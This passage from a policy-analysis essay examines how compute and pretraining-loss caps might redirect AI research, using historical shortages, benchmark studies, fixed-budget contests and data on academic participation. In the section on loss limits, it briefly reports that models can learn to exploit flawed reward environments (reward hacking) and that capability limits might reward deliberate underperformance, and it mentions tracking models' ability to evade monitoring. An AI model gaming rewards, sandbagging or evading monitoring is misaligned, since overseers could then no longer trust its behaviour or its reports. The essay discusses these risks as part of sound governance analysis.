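Innovation offset about three-quarters of the loss, but every region still had a net loss. The percentage losses are tiny because rare earths are a tiny part of these economies. Compute is one of an AI company's largest costs, so for AI the share of the loss that innovation offset is more informative than the size of the loss, though that share depends on how replaceable the input is.

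### When a ban removes the research method

The inventors of cotton gins and air conditioners needed little of the scarce input for their own experiments, whereas nuclear test bans prohibited the experiments themselves.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued testing underground. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. Its weapons laboratories then relied on computer simulation, along with laser experiments and tests of weapon materials that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The government paid for some of the world's fastest supercomputers to run the simulations, including ASCI Red, the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second.

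The direction of research clearly changed. What happened to the total amount of research is less clear, because there is no good comparison group and the end of the Cold War reduced demand for new weapons at about the same time.

The laboratories have continued to certify that existing weapons work, but simulation has replaced testing for a narrower job. It is better suited to checking how an already tested design ages than to proving that a radically new one works. The simulations also depend on data from more than 1,000 earlier American tests, which a country new to nuclear weapons would not have.

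Established AI companies would have a similar advantage under a cap on training runs. They could use records of their past large runs to judge which small-scale results are likely to hold up at scale, while newcomers would have to rely on whatever those companies had published.

Weapons researchers replaced explosions with compute, which AI researchers would lack. AI researchers would instead have to rely on theory, smaller experiments and the study of existing models.

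### What carries over to compute

A compute shortage would raise the reward for saving compute, as a shortage did for rare earths. But AI companies also need compute for their research, so a shortage would make it harder to find ways to save it, just as the test bans hindered research on weapons design.

Suppose a laboratory devotes 20% of its research to compute efficiency, and a limit then cuts its compute tenfold. On the AI Futures Model's rough estimate, its total research effort falls to 40% of the old level. To do as much efficiency research as before, the laboratory has to raise that share to 50%, and its other research falls by three-quarters. Someone counting its papers might mistake the larger share for a boom in efficiency research, although the amount of that research has not changed.

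The problem is smaller under a ceiling on single training runs, which gives companies a reason to save compute and only slightly reduces their ability to look for ways to save it. Of the proposed limits, this one is most like the cotton and rare-earth shortages. A cap on total hardware, or on the share of compute used for capabilities research, is closer to a test ban.

A legal cap also restricts quantity directly, whereas the users of cotton, energy and rare earths faced higher prices. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2, but a company at its cap would earn $10 from one more hour. A method that saves an hour is worth $10 to that company. Economists call this value a shadow price. The same method is worth only $2 to a university well below the cap, and possibly less, because chips could become cheaper if the largest companies bought fewer of them.

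A compute cap on leading companies would therefore give them the strongest reason to work on efficiency. Smaller groups might find compute easier to afford, which could help them take part, but they would have no new reason to use less of it. This counts against expecting the same limit to both widen participation and make newcomers more inventive about saving compute.

High prices also attract new supply. British mills could buy cotton from India, and the rare-earth shortage encouraged mining projects in Australia and the United States, though these took years to produce much. Under an effective cap on operations, building more chips doesn't allow more computation, so the pressure to find better algorithms could last longer than in an ordinary market.

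The appliance efficiency standards that the US Congress passed in 1987 offer some evidence on legal limits. Newell and colleagues credit the standards with 24% of the efficiency gain in room air conditioners and 68% of the gain in water heaters. However, manufacturers seem to have responded mainly by dropping their least efficient models. A compute limit might likewise improve average practice in AI without producing many new ideas.

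How long inventors expect a shortage to last also matters. By 1862, some British observers thought that the Civil War and the end of slavery would reduce American cotton supplies for a long time, perhaps permanently, which made new machinery a better investment. Patenting of key rare-earth technologies surged after 2010 and subsided once China lifted its restrictions in 2015. This is another reason to expect that short pauses would do little to change the direction of research.

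A worldwide shortage has different effects from one that spares a rival. Alfaro and colleagues also modelled a 20% cut in the global supply of rare earths, with no export restrictions. This is the closest match in these studies to a worldwide cap on compute, while US export controls on chips are more like China's export restrictions. In the model, inventors in every country shifted in the same way, so industries that depended on rare earths no longer gained ground outside China, and China lost along with everyone else.

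## Predicting which methods gain and which lead on benchmarks

If AI researchers respond to a compute limit as British engineers responded to the cotton blockade, they will change what they work on, and some methods will gain at the expense of others. To predict which, an analyst needs to find the compute budget at which a method overtakes its rivals, then check whether the limit still allows that budget. Finally, the analyst needs to identify which activities the limit doesn't count, because companies will move their effort there.

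A method that gains from a limit won't necessarily lead on benchmarks. Leaderboards rank finished models, which also differ in budget, data and amount of reinforcement learning.

### Where a method's advantage appears

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago classified seven methods as scale-dependent or scale-independent and used published results to estimate their gains. They then tested five of them in small language models built with nanoGPT, a simple public program for training models like GPT-2. Four of the methods change either attention, the calculation a transformer uses to relate each token to the others, or how chips carry out that calculation.

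| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Scale-dependent | 20-fold to 50-fold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Scale-dependent | 7-fold to 11-fold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Scale-dependent | 4.8-fold to 7-fold | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Scale-dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
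| Rotary embeddings | Scale-independent | 1.7-fold | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Scale-independent | 1.67-fold | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Scale-independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Scale-independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others, which matters most for very long texts. Multi-query attention saves memory and can let a trained model generate text up to 12 times faster, but it does little for training. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size.

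The largest gains all come from scale-dependent methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) estimates that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. He worked on the study, and his figure is rougher than the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, but both attribute most of the gain to scale-dependent methods. A very low cap would therefore remove the methods that have helped most and leave those that each save less than half the compute.

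To measure a gain, Sanderson and colleagues trained a baseline model for 50,000 steps and noted its loss. They then counted how many steps a model with the new method needed to reach the same loss. A model that reached it in 25,000 steps had a gain of 2. When a method never reached the baseline's loss, they compared how long each model took to reach the worse of the two losses.

The headline gain of 3.5-fold comes from the smaller model. In the larger one, the same three methods together gave only a 1.8-fold gain, although they are supposed to help equally at every scale. The short runs may partly explain the difference, since training the full-size model to completion takes about 600,000 steps. Rotary embeddings look steadier if we include the 1.44-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in a much smaller model. Their gains are then 1.44, 1.87 and 1.35-fold at increasing model sizes,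 with no clear trend.

The results for the scale-dependent methods are also somewhat unclear. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both had a lower final loss than the baseline. By the study's definition, their gains should be at least 1, but the published values are 0.96 and 0.93. Both methods may already have been helping at that size. Whether or not they were, they did better in the larger model than in the smaller one, so the direction of the result still holds.

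A laboratory under a compute cap also couldn't expect to get the 3.5-fold gain, because the baseline lacked layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which most modern language models already have in some form. The result is still evidence that useful scale-independent methods exist, and a compute limit would reward people who found new ones.

A rule for recognising scale-dependent methods in advance would help. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that the ones they found all seemed to involve attention, but warn that this could be a coincidence. It probably is, because mixture-of-experts usually replaces a different part of the transformer. It is safer to measure a method's gain at several sizes, tuning each model separately, and see whether the gain rises. The two nanoGPT models differed only about twofold in training compute, which is too narrow a range to predict gains at 10^24 FLOP.

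Researchers may not need enormous experiments to make these predictions. Josephson discusses Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A ceiling on each training run could still allow such experiments, but a limit of 16 chips would prohibit them.

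### Which budgets remain

The level of a compute cap determines whether a method can still be used at the scales where it does best. Mixture-of-experts does best above 10^23 FLOP, so it should keep most of its advantage under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Under a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, ordinary transformers might match it.

Many leading models already use less compute than outsiders thought. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted those models, so it would have given Anthropic little reason to change its methods. Analysts who rely on inflated estimates of training compute will expect a cap to affect companies that are already below it.

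How much a method gains also depends on whether a cap limits operations or hardware. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip. In the nanoGPT tests, it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one. Under a hardware cap, that speedup is like having 1.3 to 1.5 times as many chips, but it doesn't help under a cap on operations.

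By contrast, mixture-of-experts needs few operations per token, but the developer still has to store the whole network. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the five chips in Barnett's example hold 400 gigabytes. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, would not fit even at one byte per parameter, and training takes several times more memory than storing the parameters. A cap on operations therefore favours this design, but a tight cap on chips rules out its largest versions.

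Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives a historical reason to expect fewer surprises than supporters of limits hope for. It argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had worked out the main ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became widely used only in the 2010s, when people began training them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same kind of work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

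A compute limit changes how many chips people may use but not what those chips do well. The transformer suits graphics chips because it processes all the tokens in a text at once during training, so it would still suit them if people could use fewer. A neglected model design that needs a different kind of chip would still be at a disadvantage. It might become competitive if the limit lasted long enough for chipmakers to develop suitable chips, though they would have a smaller market to sell them in.

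### A limit on pretraining loss

The best-documented argument about diverted effort concerns a limit on pretraining loss rather than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. He wants companies to agree on a threshold, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

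*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's reasons. He expects transformative new capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. For comparison, GPT-4o's loss is about 0.90, and Cotra and Denain estimate that loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year.

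One advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that regulators wouldn't have to keep tightening it as pretraining methods improved. But a loss limit applies only to pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledged when he listed the idea's problems.

In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with examples of models that have nearly the same loss but different abilities. Faisal reports the scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

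| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

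OpenAI improved its reasoning models, o1 and o3, through reinforcement learning. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace, about 16.6 points a year on Epoch's own index. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the index may use slightly different scales.

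The comparison has other weaknesses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the companies measure loss on different data, which is why the table gives no loss for the Claude models. The capability scores also come from tests that were set up differently. But these differences don't easily explain a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models with the same loss.

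Kaplan expects companies under a loss limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks would be more dangerous. A model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan and Pachocki both have a commercial interest in the choice of metric, but the incentive Kaplan describes would exist under any rule that restricts one stage of training but not the next.

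OpenAI's history shows how much companies can achieve without lowering loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came almost three years apart. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

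This shows that the alternative was good enough to support rapid progress on benchmarks. But nobody had capped pretraining in those years, so we can't infer from it how companies would respond to a cap.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain under a loss limit. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model after pretraining). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress remained, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

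Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Half is a reasonable upper limit if companies would move staff and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would speed up that half of the work. But developers of open models can also learn from the outputs of closed ones, so some of the 6.9 points may come from better pretraining elsewhere. A limit on everyone would remove that help, so the slowdown could be larger than Ivanov estimates.

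Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less optimistic about what the limit would achieve alone. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to develop a superhuman AI researcher through later training, and that such a system could most likely build even smarter AIs despite the limit. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of rules. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, because companies could otherwise store up improvements they weren't allowed to use.

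Companies could also change a model's loss without changing the model much. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but subtler changes might be hard to distinguish from genuine research. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one.

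Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their losses per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so a rule against models with a loss below 0.9 would apply only to the second. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting for how each model splits text, and regulators could do the same.

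Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track capability after all stages of training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on final capability would cover gains from reinforcement learning, but it might reward companies for scoring badly on purpose. It would also need a rule about how long a model may think during the test.

### Other places the effort could go

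Many existing rules have a similar gap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation is based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which models face extra duties. A limit based on the same assumption would encourage companies to use more compute when running models, improve training data, or train small models on the outputs of large ones.

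Compute at the time of use is the easiest of these to turn into benchmark scores. OpenAI's published curves for an early reasoning model show its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much compute per question. The slope of a similar curve for reinforcement learning suggests that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. Reinforcement learning gave large gains when companies were spending little on it, but such gains are hard to repeat once it takes up a big part of the budget.

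A company pays for training once, but it pays for the compute used to answer each question. Suppose an answer normally costs one cent, and the company spends $1 to get a better one. Running a 500-question benchmark then costs $500 instead of $5, which is still a small expense for a company, but answering a million customer questions costs $1 million instead of $10,000. Under a cap on training, benchmark scores could therefore rise much more than the quality of the service most people get, and the highest scores might go to whoever spends the most per question.

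Improving data by choosing better text takes more people and less compute. Patel and Han found that small models gained more from better data than from better model recipes, so this work should gain from almost any cap on training runs. Generating new training data with an existing model, however, can use a lot of compute, so whether it gains depends on how the rule classifies it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose definitions for a cap of the kind Larsen and Dean suggest. They want the cap to work even if companies relabel their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They consider activities that use very little compute negligible, which leaves theoretical work and careful data selection largely unrestricted. Both should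 attract more researchers under such a cap.

Distillation benefits if the rule counts only the small model's training. A company under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train many small models on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP model it built earlier. These would probably beat small models trained from scratch. The advantage would go to companies that already own a large model, unless they let others use its outputs. It would shrink as researchers extracted most of the useful information from the old model.

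### What fixed-budget contests reward

Some research contests already limit the resources participants can use, so we can see which methods win under those limits. The four contests below each restrict something different.

| Contest | What the rules fix | What entrants compete on | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Text, target loss and eight H100s | Training time | Muon, used in the records since October 2024 |
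| AlgoPerf | Models, data, targets and hardware | Training time | Distributed Shampoo, in 2024 |
| BabyLM | 10 million or 100 million words of text | Tests of language ability | GPT-BERT, in 2024 |
| ARC Prize | Hardware and time for solving the puzzles | Puzzles solved | NVARC, in 2025 |

The record in the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in early 2025 and under two by early 2026. Most of the speedup came from many small changes, such as adopting rotary embeddings, restricting attention to nearby tokens and using less precise arithmetic for part of the network. One record came mainly from upgrading the software library. Many of these changes make better use of the chips, which cuts training time more than it cuts the number of operations, so they would help more under a cap on hardware than under a cap on FLOP.

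The best-known invention from the contest is Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that replaced AdamW for most of the network. Its first use cut the record for training a model of 124 million parameters from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, so the method also succeeded at a much larger scale.

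The size of its advantage there is less certain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind with carefully tuned versions of AdamW. They trained models of 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. If that trend continued, a small-scale contest would identify the right family of methods but greatly exaggerate how much it helps a leading company.

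AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry group MLCommons, fixes the models and data and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. It tests each algorithm on several tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. In the first results, from August 2024, Distributed Shampoo won among entries allowed separate tuning, training models about 28% faster than the baseline. Shampoo is related to Muon in that both use the structure of a layer's parameter table, whereas AdamW adjusts each number separately. Two contests with different rules favoured similar ideas, so it is less likely that either result was peculiar to one small model.

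BabyLM limits data instead of compute. Its larger allowance of 100 million words is roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden from the middle of a text. But the organisers also found a strong relationship between an entry's score and the compute used to train it. Entrants could still use more compute by training on the same text many times, so in 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the data.

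This is a small example of the diversion that critics of a loss limit predict. The contest was meant to reward efficient use of text, but it also partly rewarded people for using more of the input it didn't restrict. As far as companies have disclosed, GPT-BERT's mixture of training methods hasn't replaced ordinary next-word prediction in the largest models. Those models have far more text, so the problem the mixture solves is less pressing for them.

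In the ARC Prize, programs must work out the rule behind visual puzzles. Entrants in 2025 had 12 hours on four modest chips without internet access, at a cost of roughly 20 cents per puzzle. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. A large model wouldn't have had enough computing time to reason at length, so the team did the heavy computation beforehand. It used large models to generate practice puzzles and trained a model of about four billion parameters on them. That model then adapted further to each puzzle during the test.

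Outside the contest, more expensive systems did better on the same kind of puzzle. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 38% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at about $30. NVARC led only under the contest's budget. Its specialised model would be little use for ordinary tasks, so its success is better evidence about adapting models during a test than about which general-purpose model would lead under a cap.

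All four contests select methods that work at the scale they test, so their winners are a reasonable guide to what would do well under a very low compute cap. The winners are a poor guide to what would do well under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a method that helps only at that scale would lose in every round.

### Whether the order changes or only the gaps

A cap that equalises compute removes one of the two things that separate competing models. If a model's capability depends on effective compute, then:

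lead in effective compute = ratio of compute × ratio of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose company A trains with 10^26 FLOP, and company B trains with 10^25 FLOP but has methods four times as efficient. A leads in effective compute by a factor of 2.5. If a rule caps both at 10^24 FLOP, B leads by a factor of four. If A's methods are instead twice as efficient as B's, A leads by a factor of 20 before the cap and still leads by a factor of two afterwards.

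The order therefore changes only if the leader owes its position to compute and a rival has better methods. This is possible, since one study found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. xAI may have relied on scale for Grok 4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that it was suspected of lacking other companies' algorithmic improvements.

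But compute and good methods often go together, because companies use compute to find the methods. Josephson thinks companies with plenty of compute keep their lead partly by testing ideas at sizes large enough to reveal scale-dependent effects. On this view, a university overtaking the leading companies after a cap began would be more surprising than two of those companies swapping places.

A company's efficiency advantage may itself depend on its compute budget. If B's fourfold advantage comes from a method that helps only above 10^25 FLOP, the cap removes that advantage too. A cap on pretraining also leaves the richer company free to use more compute for reinforcement learning or for answering each question, which can restore the earlier ranking.

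Small changes in rank may not be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a cap brought several models within a few points of each other, their order could change from one set of tests to the next even if the models didn't. An analyst should consider the size of the gaps and their uncertainty before concluding that a different method has taken the lead.

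### When old models stay on the leaderboard

A leaderboard keeps its old entries when a cap begins. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best model before the cap has 160 points, and that the best models trained entirely under the cap score 140, 147 and 154 in the next three years. Methods that fit under the cap are improving by seven points a year, but a casual reader would think algorithmic progress had stopped because the top score hasn't changed.

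It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that clever methods have replaced scale. If a company gives the 160-point model more reinforcement learning and releases it under a new name with 165 points, a model from after the cap will outscore every model from before it. A small model trained on its outputs might reach 156 with only 10^23 FLOP. Both scores would depend on a pretraining run that the cap now forbids. Some limits would allow less of this, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

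To avoid both mistakes, an analyst would need to know when each model's pretraining began, how much compute went into its base model and any teacher model, and how much compute the model used per question. Models whose base and teachers all date from after the cap belong in a separate ranking. Companies don't publish most of these details. Even a complete record would miss some influence from older models, because new models train on web pages that contain text generated by older ones.

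## Judging whether more people could take part in AI research

A new method at the top of a leaderboard may come from a company that was already leading, so it doesn't show that anyone new took part. To judge whether a limit would let more people in, an analyst needs to know how much a lack of compute keeps people out now and how much the limit would change their position. Historical data suggest that the shift to methods that need a lot of compute pushed some universities out of leading conferences. But researchers more often say they are held back by a lack of people or data than by a lack of compute.

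### Who gained and who lost after 2012

In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and surprised most of the field. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treat this win as the moment when AI research began to need much more compute. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had barely affected.

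They used the generalised synthetic control method, which combines the trends at the other conferences into an artificial comparison for each AI conference. If the comparison closely matches the AI conference before 2012, the gap afterwards is an estimate of deep learning's effect. The table gives this gap in papers per conference per year. The first count credits a paper once to every group with an author on it, while the second divides each paper among its authors and their employers.

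| Group | Change, counting every group on a paper | Change, dividing each paper |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

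Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied their method to large technology companies' papers at two software engineering conferences, or when they used a false date of 2009 for the breakthrough. The method itself is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

It is less certain how much of the divergence is due to compute. After 2012, companies also had more reason to collect data, hire AI researchers and publish. Large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a study that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Their analysis of the papers' wording supports a role for compute, but they attribute the divergence to compute only "in part", and a compute limit would not undo the part that has other causes.

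Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academic laboratories produced about 65% of the notable models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Across the 25 largest topics in machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

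This is a correlation, and the academic-only count also falls when a professor starts writing papers with a company, even though the professor is still doing research. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared recent conferences with those around 2010 and found that joint work has grown. But companies tend to work with prestigious universities. Ahmed and Wahed estimate that companies added 26 papers per conference per year with the top 50 universities, and only four with those ranked 301–500.

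### What researchers say they lack

In the Georgetown survey, by contrast, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. The survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), received 410 complete and 123 partial responses in 2022 from US researchers who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI jobs in industry.

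Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of chip-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. But these figures count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used hardware about five times as powerful.

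Heavy users of compute were the exception, as they worried more about future access and more often made compute their first spending priority. CSET therefore warns that programmes offering large-scale compute could widen existing inequalities, presumably because the people best placed to use it already have the most compute.

Both kinds of evidence could be accurate. Ahmed and Wahed could see universities falling behind, while Gelles and colleagues mostly surveyed people who had stayed in the field. A survey of published authors can't count those who gave up for lack of chips. It may also miss researchers who switched years ago to topics that needed less compute and no longer think of compute as an obstacle.

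The answers also predate ChatGPT. AI models can now write and run many of the experiments for which a laboratory in 2022 had to hire programmers, so money spent on compute also buys some of the labour that respondents wanted. Compute might rank higher if the survey were repeated today.

### More papers and a wider gap in chips

Newer data show a growing field in which most academics have very little hardware. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents typically had one to eight chips for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. The sample is small, and recruiting through social media and word of mouth may have attracted people with complaints. But *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities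 in Australia* (2025) reports a similar scale, with an average of 355 graphics chips per 1,000 active users.

Companies, meanwhile, produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Academics have kept publishing anyway. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified AI preprints by their authors' employers:

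| Authors | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 5,241 | 18,335 |
| Industry only | 729 | 2,594 |
| Both | 2,528 | 7,441 |
| Unknown | 4,021 | 16,462 |

Maganur and Kejriwal also checked 50 of the unknown papers from each year by hand. If we divide the rest in the same proportions, academic-only teams wrote about 64% of the papers in both years. The largest companies' clusters grew enormously over the same period.

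This doesn't prove that more people took part. The study counts a person once for each paper they write, and AI tools have made papers quicker to write. It also includes preprints on every AI topic, many of which need little compute, whereas Ahmed and Wahed studied conferences with limited space. Academics may have kept their share of AI research as a whole while their share of the research that needs large models fell.

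*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that recognition was also spread more widely than hardware. A small group of papers accounted for much of the reported chip capacity, while citations and awards were far less concentrated. Knowing a paper's total chip capacity did little to improve predictions of its citations. But many papers didn't report their hardware, and the study covers only accepted papers, so it misses researchers who lacked the compute to get a paper accepted.

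### Why efficiency alone doesn't close the gap

Supporters of limits expect better algorithms to help small groups. They would, but they help large groups too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either change lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can reach (the performance effect).

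In a hypothetical example, performance rises by 10 points whenever effective compute rises tenfold. A university spends $100,000 on training and reaches 50 points, while a company spends $1 billion, 10,000 times as much, and reaches 90. Efficiency then improves tenfold in a year. With the same budgets, the university can now reach 60 points, which would have cost it $1 million a year earlier, but the company can reach 100, so the gap is still 40 points.

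Now suppose a limit cuts the company's spending to $100 million and slows the year's efficiency gain to fivefold. The company ends the year on 87 points and the university on 57. The limit narrows the gap to 30 points but leaves the university's model three points worse than it would have been otherwise. This helps the university if its researchers need to compete with the company, but not if they just need a good model to study.

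If capability were capped at 90 points, by contrast, the company would stop there while the university kept improving by seven to ten points a year, catching up in about four to six years. Pilz and colleagues describe the same process for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, where the leaders have almost no room to improve.

The example assumes that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may keep some of their algorithms secret, and scale-dependent methods help those with small budgets less, or not at all. Both would slow the university down.

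### A group with eight chips

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in late November 2026 was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. Several companies use it. The table compares it with a university group that has eight H100s, assuming that every chip runs at full speed and that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

| | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 after a tenfold cut | University group |
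|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 | 147,500 | 8 |
| Multiple of the group's capacity | 184,000 | 18,400 | 1 |
| Time to perform 10^22 FLOP | 7 seconds | 68 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | 11 minutes | 1.9 hours | 4 years |

After the cut, Colossus 2 still has 18,400 times the group's capacity. A regulator would have to leave it with only 80 chips to bring the ratio down to ten.

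A tenfold cut would take the largest data centre back to a capacity between the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI recorded for the largest in September 2024 and the 200,000 it recorded in February 2025. Universities were not close to the frontier then. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that Epoch AI identified no notable models from academia in 2024. The record for the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months. If a rule made a single cut and then allowed growth at that pace, the largest data centre would recover its old capacity in less than two years.

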